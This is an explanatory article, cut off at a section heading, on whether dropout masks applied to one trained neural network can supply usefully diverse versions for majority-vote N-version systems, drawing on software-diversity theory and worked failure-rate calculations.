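# Do dropout variants of one base model give real diversity for N-version AI systems?

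## N-version redundancy and dropout

An N-version system runs several versions of one component on the same input and combines their outputs, usually by majority vote, so that the other versions mask an error in any one of them. Engineers first used this method for ordinary software, including in aircraft and railways, and researchers now use it for machine learning too, where the component is often a neural network that classifies images or detects objects in them. Separate versions take a lot of work to make. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network, could be an easier way to produce them from copies of one trained network, with a different set of parts switched off in each copy. The redundancy is less useful the more often the copies fail on the same inputs.

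### N-version programming and voting

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in 1977, from work begun at the University of California, Los Angeles in 1975. Hardware designers already ran two, three or four identical channels in parallel to protect against physical faults, which occur at random and seldom affect two channels at once. But a software bug is a design mistake. Copying the program also copies the bug, as Avizienis explained in *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), so every copy fails on the same input.

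Chen and Avizienis therefore proposed having separate teams write N programs from one specification, which states what the program must do but not how. The teams do not talk to each other, and they use different algorithms, languages and tools where practical. Avizienis lists the "fault leaks" that the isolation rules are meant to stop, including casual conversation and a flawed manual or faulty compiler that two teams share. A supervising program runs the finished versions and passes their outputs to a voter. The method depends on what its inventors called a fundamental conjecture, that separate programming efforts make identical faults in two or more versions much less likely. The idea is older than electronic computers. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same calculation to separate "computers" (then a word for people),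 who should preferably use different methods.

In a hypothetical example, three versions of a traffic-sign classifier receive the same images, and the voter accepts any answer that at least two of them give.

| Sign in the image | Version A | Version B | Version C | Outcome of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| Stop, with a sticker on it | stop | yield | stop | stop (correct, despite B) |
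| Speed limit 30, in fog | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 (wrong, despite C) |
| Yield, at night | stop | yield | no entry | no majority |

The voter has no access to the right answer in any row. It masks B's error on the stickered sign only because A and C do not make the same error, and in the fog it discards the one correct answer. Whether the last row counts as a failure depends on the application. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, software researchers who tested the method in the 1980s, count it as one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, because a system that produces no output has not done its job. If a system can stop safely, the disagreement may be a useful alarm. Two versions are enough to raise that alarm, although they cannot show which of the two is wrong.

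Suppose each of the three versions fails on 10 per cent of inputs, with failure independence, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not change the chance that another fails on it. All three then fail together on 0.1 per cent of inputs and exactly two fail on 2.7 per cent, so a majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent. If the three versions always fail together, a majority is wrong on 10 per cent, the same failure rate as a single version.

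Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) distinguishes two assumptions. The first is that separate development produces different faults. The second, much stronger, is that versions fail independently, so the probability that two versions both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Knight and Leveson tested the stronger assumption on 27 separately written programs and rejected it. In their reply to critics, they added that many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Assessing diversity therefore requires comparing failures input by input, not just comparing faults. There is little alternative for neural networks, because nobody can trace their failures to a faulty line of code.

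N versions of a program cost around N times as much as one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This cost kept N-version programming mostly within safety-critical systems until language models made programs cheap to write and revived interest. The System Dependability Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Tsukuba, rates the cost of N-version programming as high and that of N-version machine learning as low. N-version machine learning gets its diversity from learning algorithms, training settings and input data rather than from different teams and programming languages. A typical system, described in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), combines three networks of different design (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0), all of which must be trained and stored.

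### How dropout works

A neural network consists of computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a classifier, the last layer gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the network's answers on a set of examples.

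Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, presented dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits accidental patterns in its training examples that do not recur in new data. Each time an example passes through the network during training, the procedure draws a new dropout mask, a list of which units are on and which are off. Each unit stays on with a fixed probability p, independently of the others; for units inside the network, p = 0.5 was close to the best value on a wide range of tasks. A unit that is off outputs zero. The remaining "thinned" network makes its prediction, and the training step adjusts only that network's weights. Since any unit's neighbours may be missing on the next example, a unit has to be useful in many combinations. On a standard set of handwritten digits, dropout reduced the error from about 1.60 per cent, for the best comparable network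 without it, to 1.35 per cent.

A network with n units has 2^n possible masks, so ten units give 1,024 thinned networks, all of which share the same weights. According to *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013), the vast majority of thinned networks typically never receive a training step. If one of these networks works, it is because its shared weights were useful under other masks.

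In normal use there are no masks and every unit is on, so without a correction each layer would receive larger sums than it did in training. The standard procedure corrects this by multiplying the weights leaving each unit by p. Take a unit with output 2, an outgoing weight of 0.5 and p = 0.5. In training it contributes 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, each half of the time, which averages 0.5. In normal use the weight becomes 0.25, so the unit always contributes 0.5. Some implementations scale the outputs up during training instead, which the *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out has the same effect. A single run of the full network with rescaled weights approximates an average over all the thinned networks. The full network gives the same answer every time it is run on the same input, so ordinary dropout gives an engineer only one version.

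Monte Carlo dropout gets many versions from one network by continuing to apply random dropout masks after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) run the trained network T times on an input, each time with a new mask, then average the outputs and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. They justify this mathematically as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages over many plausible settings of the weights. The method needs no further training, and the T runs can be done in parallel. It has become a standard baseline, though *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that it usually needs many runs to produce sufficiently diverse outputs.

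Dropout is usually compared with a deep ensemble, which is several networks of the same design, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks and average their predicted probabilities. They trained every network on the whole training set. Random starting weights and a random order of examples were enough for good performance, and training each network on a different resample of the data made results worse. Five networks need roughly five times the training and storage of one. Both dropout and deep ensembles are still in use. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, compare them for separating real astronomical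 events from artefacts in telescope images.

Both methods average the versions' probabilities, whereas a classic N-version system takes a vote, and the two rules can give different results. If three versions choose between two classes and give the correct one probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the correct class wins the vote two to one. Its average probability is only 0.38, so averaging selects the wrong class. A good result for an averaged ensemble is therefore only indirect evidence about a voted one.

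### Three kinds of dropout variant

A dropout variant is a single trained network, the base model, run under one particular dropout mask. The term covers three constructions that are less alike than the shared name implies.

**Fresh random masks on one trained network.** This method is Monte Carlo dropout with a vote added. The system draws N masks, runs the network once with each, turns each output into a class and counts the votes. The variants overlap heavily. Common dropout rates are 10 to 20 per cent, and at 20 per cent a unit used in one variant has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in the next. Whether the system draws new masks for every input matters more for voting than for averaging. If it does, "version 2" is a different network each time, so nobody can test it or keep a record of its failures, and the system may classify the same image differently the second time. Drawing N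 masks once and keeping them solves this by making each version a fixed thinned network, though quite possibly one whose exact mask never came up in training.

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) presents a method in which the designer chooses a small set of masks before training. Each training example passes through one mask, picked at random, and in use the network runs once under every mask. To build a voting system, an engineer stores one set of weights and N masks, and feeds the N outputs to the voter. Each version has a fixed mask and has been trained with it, but versions whose masks overlap still share some weights, which both versions' training examples adjust.

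**Disjoint masks trained separately.** *Ex uno plures* (Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu, 2021) divides the weights of a network into sets that do not overlap, for instance five sets of 20 per cent each, and trains each set as a separate small network. The paper calls this orthogonal dropout. As with Masksembles, one stored network is run N times, each time with a different mask, and the outputs go to the voter. But training one version does not change the weights of the others. The versions share their training data, their general design and, in the default form, a final layer whose weights are random and never trained. Calling them variants of one base model stretches the term, because they are close to a deep ensemble of small networks stored in one file. The drawback is that, with five sets, each version has only a fifth of the weights.

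Durasov and colleagues describe Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as the two ends of a continuous range. Monte Carlo dropout gives a practically unlimited number of highly correlated models, while a deep ensemble gives a few independent ones. Fresh masks belong at the correlated end and disjoint masks near the independent end, so a finding about one construction does not necessarily apply to another.

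### What the vote has to achieve

Without masks, this kind of redundancy would do almost nothing. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) skips the experiment with two identical networks because comparing them would reveal only random hardware errors, such as a bit flipped by radiation. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) warns that identical copies of a model could all fail in the same way, and suggests different designs, different training data or deep ensembles. Dropout masks make the copies' computations differ, but they don't necessarily make their failures differ.

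Dropout variants should be judged by how far a vote among them lowers the failure rate below that of a single ordinary run of the base model, and by how much of the reduction expected from independent failures the vote achieves. The baseline matters because the full network already approximates an average over its thinned versions. A vote can therefore beat every variant without beating the full network, while using N times the compute. If the masks cause errors that the full network would not have made, the variants will often disagree, but the vote will mostly be correcting those added errors.

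*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a measure called "redundancy effectiveness" for programs written by language models. It is the gain in accuracy from voting over the average single version, divided by the gain expected if the versions failed independently. With three versions that are each right 90 per cent of the time, independent failures would give a vote 97.2 per cent accuracy, a gain of 7.2 points. A vote that reaches 91.8 per cent gains 1.8 points, a quarter of that. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, set the upper limit for any voting rule at the share of cases in which at least one version is correct, because no vote can recover an error that all versions make.

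Two variants can fail together far more often than independence predicts and still differ enough to be useful. Suppose each fails on 5 per cent of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25 per cent. If both actually fail on 3 per cent, that is twelve times the prediction, and any safety calculation that assumed independence would be badly wrong. But when a given variant fails, the other is still right 40 per cent of the time, and a voter or an alarm can use that disagreement.

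Those who favour dropout variants argue that this partial diversity is enough to catch some errors, and that the versions need little beyond extra runs. Their opponents reply that versions of one model are error-prone on the same inputs, so the vote tends to fail where the base model fails, and agreement among several near-copies can be mistaken for confirmation.

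## The case for: cheap versions with partial diversity

Cost held back N-version programming, but it is a much weaker objection for a learned component, because another version takes more computation and no new programming. In *New Wine in an Old Bottle*, Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) argue that this makes it possible to run hundreds of diverse replicas, their word for versions. They argue that the balance of costs and benefits has changed, but do not dispute the older criticism that separately written programs tend to fail together on difficult inputs.

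Learned components also have more errors to remove. According to the slides for the talk *N-Version Programming for ML Components* (2020), engineers usually measure the reliability of ordinary software in "nines" (99.9 per cent and upwards), whereas deep neural networks commonly have accuracies of 75 to 90 per cent. But voting removes a smaller share of errors when each version fails often. If three versions each fail independently on 20 per cent of inputs, a majority fails on 10.4 per cent, so the vote removes about half of the errors but the system still fails often. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the vote would remove 97 per cent of the errors.

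Gujarati and colleagues suggest making replicas with different network structures, different random choices in training, or different ways of executing the same model. They do not mention dropout, which would reduce training and storage further because N dropout variants can share one training run and one stored set of weights. It would not reduce the computation needed to run them. According to *MarMot* (2023), a study of monitors for self-driving systems, Monte Carlo dropout needs about as much computation in use as a deep ensemble.

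### The supply of masks

Dropout can produce a vast number of versions from one base model, because each unit that can be switched off doubles the number of possible masks. In *Understanding Dropout*, Baldi and Sadowski simulate a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units each. Masks on those layers alone give 2^4,800 possible subnetworks, a number with 1,445 digits.

Baldi and Sadowski also show why these subnetworks can reasonably be treated as an ensemble. For a single unit with a logistic (S-shaped) output, running it with rescaled weights gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of all its subnetworks' outputs. In deep networks, this holds only approximately. For any convex measure of error, such as squared error, the combined output's error is smaller than the subnetworks' average error.

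The number of masks is a poor guide to how different the variants are. If one random mask keeps 2,400 of the 4,800 units on, a second mask with the same chance of keeping each unit will keep about 1,200 of those 2,400, rarely more than 75 above or below that. Almost every pair therefore overlaps to nearly the same extent, and drawing more masks will not produce a pair with little in common. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* compares dropout with bagging, which trains each member of an ensemble on a different random sample of the data, and cautions that much of what researchers know about bagging may not apply to dropout because dropout's members share their weights.

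Dropout training also discourages disagreement. For a single linear unit, Baldi and Sadowski show that the procedure on average minimises

½(t − Σ pᵢwᵢIᵢ)² + ½ Σ wᵢ²Iᵢ² Var(δᵢ)

Here t is the right answer, Iᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its weight, δᵢ is 1 if the input is on and 0 if it is off, and pᵢ is the chance that it is on. The left-hand term is the error of the averaged ensemble. The right-hand term is half the variance of the unit's output across masks. Training penalizes this variance, which makes the subnetworks' answers more alike. Roughly the same holds for a logistic unit. The penalty applies to the training examples, so the subnetworks have more room to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

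### Masks as plausible models

Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument gives a reason to expect dropout variants to disagree where the base model is uncertain. Bayesian statisticians describe the range of plausible weights with a probability distribution called the posterior, which is too complicated to calculate for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a distribution that can be sampled easily by setting random columns of each trained weight matrix to zero, which is equivalent to switching off units. They prove that dropout training in effect reduces the mismatch between this distribution and the posterior of a related statistical model, the deep Gaussian process.

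On this reading, each dropout variant is a plausible model of the data, not just a damaged copy of the full network. Variants should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ otherwise.

An experiment by Gal and Ghahramani illustrates this. They trained several models on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them predict values well beyond the period the data covered. The full network, with no masks, gave an implausible value with high confidence. The average over many masks was also wrong, but the individual runs varied widely, which indicated that the prediction was unreliable. The spread kept increasing with distance from the data in networks with one common type of unit (ReLU), but levelled off with another (tanh).

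The Bayesian argument supports partial diversity, most of it on inputs unlike the training data. It does not establish that the variants fail independently, because they are all samples from one distribution, which depends on one set of training data and one network design. If that distribution is narrow, the variants will be nearly identical.

### The nearest published designs

No published N-version system appears to use dropout masks as its versions. In *NV-DNN*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) apply N-version programming to deep neural networks, but they train the versions independently and vary the training, the network and the data. *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) comes closer because it treats a trained network as an ensemble with one member per mask. It examines how to choose the set of masks to improve uncertainty estimates, but it does not have the members vote.

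Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, use dropout to help a single small network tolerate the loss of some of its units. They run each unit on its own microcomputer, which costs $2 to $5, and argue that dropout training can let the network keep its accuracy when up to 15 per cent of the units fail. This supports the idea that a thinned network can still do its job, as every version in a voting system must. But because they use only one network, there are no other versions to outvote a wrong answer.

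The case for dropout variants combines a cost argument from reliability engineering with a technique from uncertainty estimation, and the evidence for it comes from each part separately.

### A model with shared and separate parts

Gujarati and colleagues offer a way to calculate what partial diversity would be worth. Their mathematical model divides each replica into two notional parts. The identity part is the same in every replica, so a common cause makes all the identity parts fail together. The diversity part differs from replica to replica, and the model assumes that these parts fail independently even when the cause is common. A weighted geometric mean combines the two:

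R = R_identity^(1 − d) × R_diversity^d

R is the reliability of one replica and d is the diversity percentage, written as a fraction. At d = 0 the replicas are identical, and at d = 1 they share nothing.

The researchers took the reliability figures from earlier measurements of neural networks on faulty accelerator chips. Their fitted curve for a speech-recognition task was R(x) = 77.4e^(−0.11x) per cent, where x is the number of permanent hardware faults. A single replica is right 77.4 per cent of the time with no faults, 44.7 per cent with five and 25.8 per cent with ten. They used this curve for both parts of every replica and calculated the reliability of systems with up to 64 replicas.

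In the main example, diversity was 50 per cent and the system accepted an answer once two replicas agreed. Under these conditions, adding replicas always helped. Running the replicas concurrently was usually more reliable than running them one after another, because a permanent fault in a sequential system caused correlated failures in the identity parts. But after enough faults, some sequential systems did better than some concurrent ones.

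A simplified calculation shows how strongly reliability depends on diversity. Suppose there are no hardware faults and the identity parts either all work or all fail. At 50 per cent diversity, the identity part contributes a factor of √0.774, or 0.88, so the system's reliability cannot exceed 88 per cent, however many replicas it has. At 10 per cent diversity the ceiling is 79.4 per cent, hardly better than a single replica. Gujarati and colleagues varied the diversity of a 32-replica system from 0 to 100 per cent and likewise found that, with enough diversity, even sequential systems could become more reliable.

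The benefit of extra replicas also depends on the quorum, the number of replicas that must agree. When a majority had to agree, extra replicas helped only up to a certain number of faults. With ten faults, each replica is right about a quarter of the time. If 32 such replicas failed independently, at least two would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a majority would be right less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

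A quorum of two looks far better on these figures, but replicas that are wrong can also agree with each other. In digit recognition, about 24 wrong answers would fall on only nine possible wrong digits, so at least one wrong digit would also reach the quorum. Accepting any two matching answers is safe only if replicas rarely make the same mistake.

Gujarati and colleagues assumed the diversity percentage in their model and did not measure it on any set of networks. They leave open whether replicas can reach such high diversity, whether it can be quantified, and whether the division into two parts holds in practice. The model does not justify calculating the percentage from the overlap between dropout masks, for example by counting variants that share 80 per cent of their units as 20 per cent diverse, because two networks can share few units and still fail on the same inputs.

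Some of the same researchers have since used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the best candidates, to search for diverse ensembles that withstand faults in their training data (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025). These ensembles were on average 9 per cent more resilient than bagging and 28 per cent more resilient than ensembles chosen at random.

### Model diversity and input diversity

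Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, defines diversity by failures, which makes it possible to measure. Model diversity comes from giving the same input to different models. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of inputs on which two models fail, their overlap is

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|)

α is the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes. It ranges from 0, when the two never fail on the same input, to 1, when the weaker model fails on every input that the better one does. If two versions each fail on 5 per cent of inputs and both fail on 3 per cent, α is 0.6. If their failures were independent, it would be 0.05.

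Input diversity comes from giving one model different inputs that have the same correct answer, such as pictures of a traffic light from two cameras. Machida measures it with β, the probability that the model fails on one input given that it failed on the other. A lower β means more diversity.

In Machida's formulas, a two-version system fails only when both outputs are wrong. If a single model fails at rate f, two equally reliable models on one input fail at rate αf, and one model on two inputs fails at rate βf. With f = 20 per cent, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, these rates are 10 and 8 per cent. Two models with two different inputs would fail about 6 per cent of the time. All three figures are best cases, because the system still has to choose which output to accept when the two differ.

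Dropout masks create model diversity, so the case for them depends on a low α. Input diversity is an alternative that also needs only one trained network. An engineer could combine the two by giving each dropout variant a slightly different image.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits Knight and Leveson's experiment using programs written by AI agents, and applies the argument for partial diversity to software. Correlated failures rule out the ideal case, but this "does not by itself imply that N-version is useless".

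### Disagreement as an alarm

Partial diversity may be more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. A vote corrects the base model's mistake only if most variants avoid it, but a system can flag a possible error when just one variant gives a different answer.

Gal and Ghahramani suggest passing uncertain inputs to a human, as a post office might when sorting letters by zip code. In one test, they rotated an image of a handwritten 1 to 12 successive positions and ran a digit classifier 100 times on each resulting image, with new dropout masks each time. The classifier labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Its outputs for the two images labelled as 5 varied so much between runs that Gal and Ghahramani would have wanted a person to label them.

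Machida reached a similar view in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* by comparing versions made in other ways. An image-recognition network misclassified 109 of 10,000 handwritten digits, an accuracy of 98.91 per cent. A vote between this network and two weaker models was right only 98.07 per cent of the time. Readers can calculate from the published counts what would have happened if any disagreement had raised an alarm.

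| What the network's answer was compared with | Network's errors flagged, out of 109 | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two other kinds of model (a random forest and a support vector machine) | at least 43 | 330 |
| Two neural networks of different designs | at least 80 | 125 |
| The same network's answers for shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the image | at least 66 | 864 |

The alarm would have caught many errors that a vote could not reliably correct, but it would also have raised false alarms. Comparing networks of different designs worked best, with fewer than two false alarms for each error caught, compared with about 13 for the distorted images. Machida concluded that diverse versions are mainly useful for detecting errors. The comparison did not include dropout variants, but the same trade-off would apply to them, and a variant that made many errors of its own would raise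 many false alarms.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the variance across Monte Carlo dropout runs as a warning that a self-driving system may misbehave. Variance should stay low on inputs that the training data cover and rise on others. An engineer has to choose the dropout rate and the number of runs, and needs access to the network's internals to keep dropout switched on.

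Jin, Li and colleagues (2019) tested dropout ensembles more directly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*. They wanted to catch faults in chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning, while the symptoms were still slight. Training data often lack examples of slight faults, and an ordinary network trained on healthy and severely faulty machines tends to place a sharp boundary between them and classify almost everything on either side with confidence. In a simple two-dimensional example, Monte Carlo dropout gave higher variance in the gap between the two groups, and the researchers proposed treating high variance as a reason to inspect a machine.

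Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared dropout with bagging in *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough*. They used sensor data from a 90-ton chiller with six types of fault, each at four levels of severity, and a set of wine measurements in which lower ratings stood in for more severe faults. They trained the models only on normal and severe cases, and mainly tested whether the models could detect the levels in between.

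To make use of disagreement, the researchers scored each case by taking the average probability that it was normal and subtracting the standard deviation across the ensemble. If three variants give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.70 but the score is 0.56. If all three give 0.70, the score stays at 0.70. If scores below 0.6 raise an alarm, only the first case would raise one.

This adjustment improved the dropout ensembles only slightly, and adding more members hardly affected how many faults they detected. In a network with a dropout rate of 15 per cent, the members had almost the same detection record, and combining them gave a result close to that of any one member. Jin and colleagues attributed this to a lack of diversity. Larger ensembles did help to identify the type of fault, raising accuracy on the chiller data by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Overall, dropout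 was slightly worse than bagging at both detecting and identifying faults, but the researchers still considered it an alternative to bagging because it took less effort to train.

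## The case against: versions drawn from one model share their hard inputs

The dropout networks that Jin and colleagues tested on chillers had almost identical detection records. Reliability engineers worked out a general explanation for such results in the 1980s. Some inputs are harder than others, and if most possible versions fail on the hard ones, two versions will often fail together there, even when neither has influenced the other. The engineers were studying handwritten programs, but their explanation applies more exactly to random dropout masks.

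### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all in Pascal and from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

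Before entering the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set, so that the tests would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on another million random tests and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already been tested on several million. Each test produced 241 results, and a program failed the test if any of them was wrong.

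The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of about 0.07 per cent. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code calculates that independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such tests. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

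Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests, so a shared university does not explain the pattern. One Virginia program failed 323 of the million tests, and one Irvine program failed all 323 of those. The Irvine program failed only 936 tests in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect them to share about 0.3 failures.

Some shared failures occurred because programmers made the same mistake. The task requires a check on whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because their algorithms differed, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. Four programmers made another mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles,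 which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA rejected the finding. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as UCLA practised it. In their view, the programs were too small and tested too little, and a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults.

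Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. The average program in one of those experiments failed on 27 per cent of inputs, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its test cases may have been unusually difficult. The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults, and that nobody had tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

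Critics objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system as having failed if a majority of its programs were wrong on a test, even if they were wrong in different ways. The critics suggested voting on each of the 241 results separately, but when Knight and Leveson redid the analysis that way, they got identical results. The best evidence supporting Knight and Leveson came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed it included John Kelly, one of the critics, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

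Bishop also questions the choice of task. The launch program contains many OR operations, which give "true" if any of several inputs is true. A wrong value at one input therefore affects the result only when all the other inputs are false. That depends on the test case, so errors in different programs tend to show up on the same tests. If the correct output is false on 1 per cent of tests, internal errors that are independent will appear together 100 times as often as independence predicts. Bishop concludes that the launch task could be something of a worst case. But the NASA task gave much less scope for this effect, and its programs still failed together. A 2026 repetition of the launch experiment with AI-written programs also found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

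Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and said that N-version programming might still work. But given their result and the later NASA experiment, multiplying two versions' failure rates to get the failure rate of the pair is not justified.

### Why independent draws fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how separately developed programs can fail on the same inputs. They consider the population of programs that people might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of this population that fails on x. They call θ the intensity of coincident errors, though later writers call it the difficulty function.

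Now draw two programs from the population at random, independently of each other. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The failure rates over all inputs are averages of these quantities:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs, and Var for the variance. The last step follows from the definition of variance. If the two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability (E[θ])². A variance cannot be negative, so on average a pair fails together at least that often. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

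Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under a second, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 16 per cent of the time under the first condition and 36 per cent under the second, an average of 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the coins were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one makes it more likely that the second condition holds, and so that the other coin also lands tails.

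A program's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) show in *Modelling software design diversity* that once one program has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same input rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], where θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. When failures are rare, even a small variance can make this increase large.

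Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical population of programs that failed 2 times in 10,000 on average, with no input making more than a tenth of them fail. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

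Their model also shows the limit of voting. As the number of programs grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right on any input where θ(x) is below one half, and almost certain to be wrong where it is above one half. The failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs on which most of the population fails, with an input on which exactly half fails counted as half. If there are any such inputs, adding versions will not bring the rate to zero, and a small group can sometimes do slightly better than a very large one.

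The theorem describes the average pair of programs. Two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs, and so fail together less often than independent programs would, but other pairs must then fail together more often.

### Random masks as the ideal case

This model is an idealisation for software. Nobody can list all the programs that people might write, or sample from them at random, and real programmers share textbooks and teachers. Littlewood and colleagues point out that an engineer is unlikely to be able to estimate θ(x) for a new project, because that would take many independently written programs.

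Once a network has been trained, the theorem applies exactly to versions made with random dropout masks. The population is the set of possible masks, the dropout rate fixes the probability of each one, and a random number generator draws them independently. θ(x) is the probability that a random mask makes the base model fail on x. Anyone with a labelled image can estimate it by running the network under 1,000 masks and counting the errors. The network's design, its training data and the dropout rate can change θ, but they cannot make the variance of θ negative.

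If an engineer draws three masks once and stores them, the formula gives the average joint failure rate over all the sets the engineer might have drawn, and a lucky set can have a lower rate. If the system draws new masks for every input, good and bad draws even out, and the system's long-run joint failure rate approaches the formula's value.

The theorem does not say how large the variance is. At one extreme, the masks make no difference to the answers, so θ(x) is always 0 or 1. The variants are then copies of each other. At the other extreme, the same proportion of masks fails on every input and the variants fail independently. A failure correlation can express where a base model lies between the two:

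ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ] × (1 − E[θ]))

This measure is 0 for independent variants and 1 for copies. Lowering the dropout rate makes the variants more like copies. Raising it lets them differ more, but also damages each one more.

The result assumes that versions are drawn independently from one finished network. It does not cover masks that a designer selects, or versions trained with their masks in place, such as those in Masksembles.

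### A worked example

Suppose that 4 per cent of a classifier's inputs are hard, and that 90 per cent of dropout masks fail on each of them. On each of the other 96 per cent of inputs, about 1.46 per cent of masks fail. A single variant then errs on 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.0146 = 5 per cent of inputs. These numbers are invented, but a network could plausibly get a small set of inputs wrong most of the time and make occasional errors on the rest.

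If two variants failed independently, both would fail on 0.05² = 0.25 per cent of inputs. The true figure is

0.04 × 0.90² + 0.96 × 0.0146² = 3.26 per cent

which is 13 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs. Once one variant has failed, the chance that another fails on the same input is 65 per cent.

A two-out-of-three vote fails on an input when at least two of the three variants fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This probability is 97.2 per cent on a hard input and about 0.06 per cent on an easy one. Overall, the vote fails on 3.95 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.725 per cent if the variants failed independently.

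| Number of variants | Failure rate if failures were independent | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.725% | 3.95% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 3.97% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 3.99% |
| Very many | 0% | 4% |

Voting among three variants removes about a fifth of a single variant's errors, a quarter of the reduction expected if their errors were independent. All of the improvement is on the easy inputs, where errors fall from 1.4 per cent of all inputs to 0.06 per cent. On the hard inputs, the vote does slightly worse than a single variant, because at least two of the three variants must be right and only one dropout mask in ten gives the right answer.

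This is also why five variants do worse than three. Only a minority of masks get a hard input right, but in a small group they sometimes form a majority by luck. This happens less often in larger groups. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in one of their examples, where the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and adding more increased it.

### The effective number of versions

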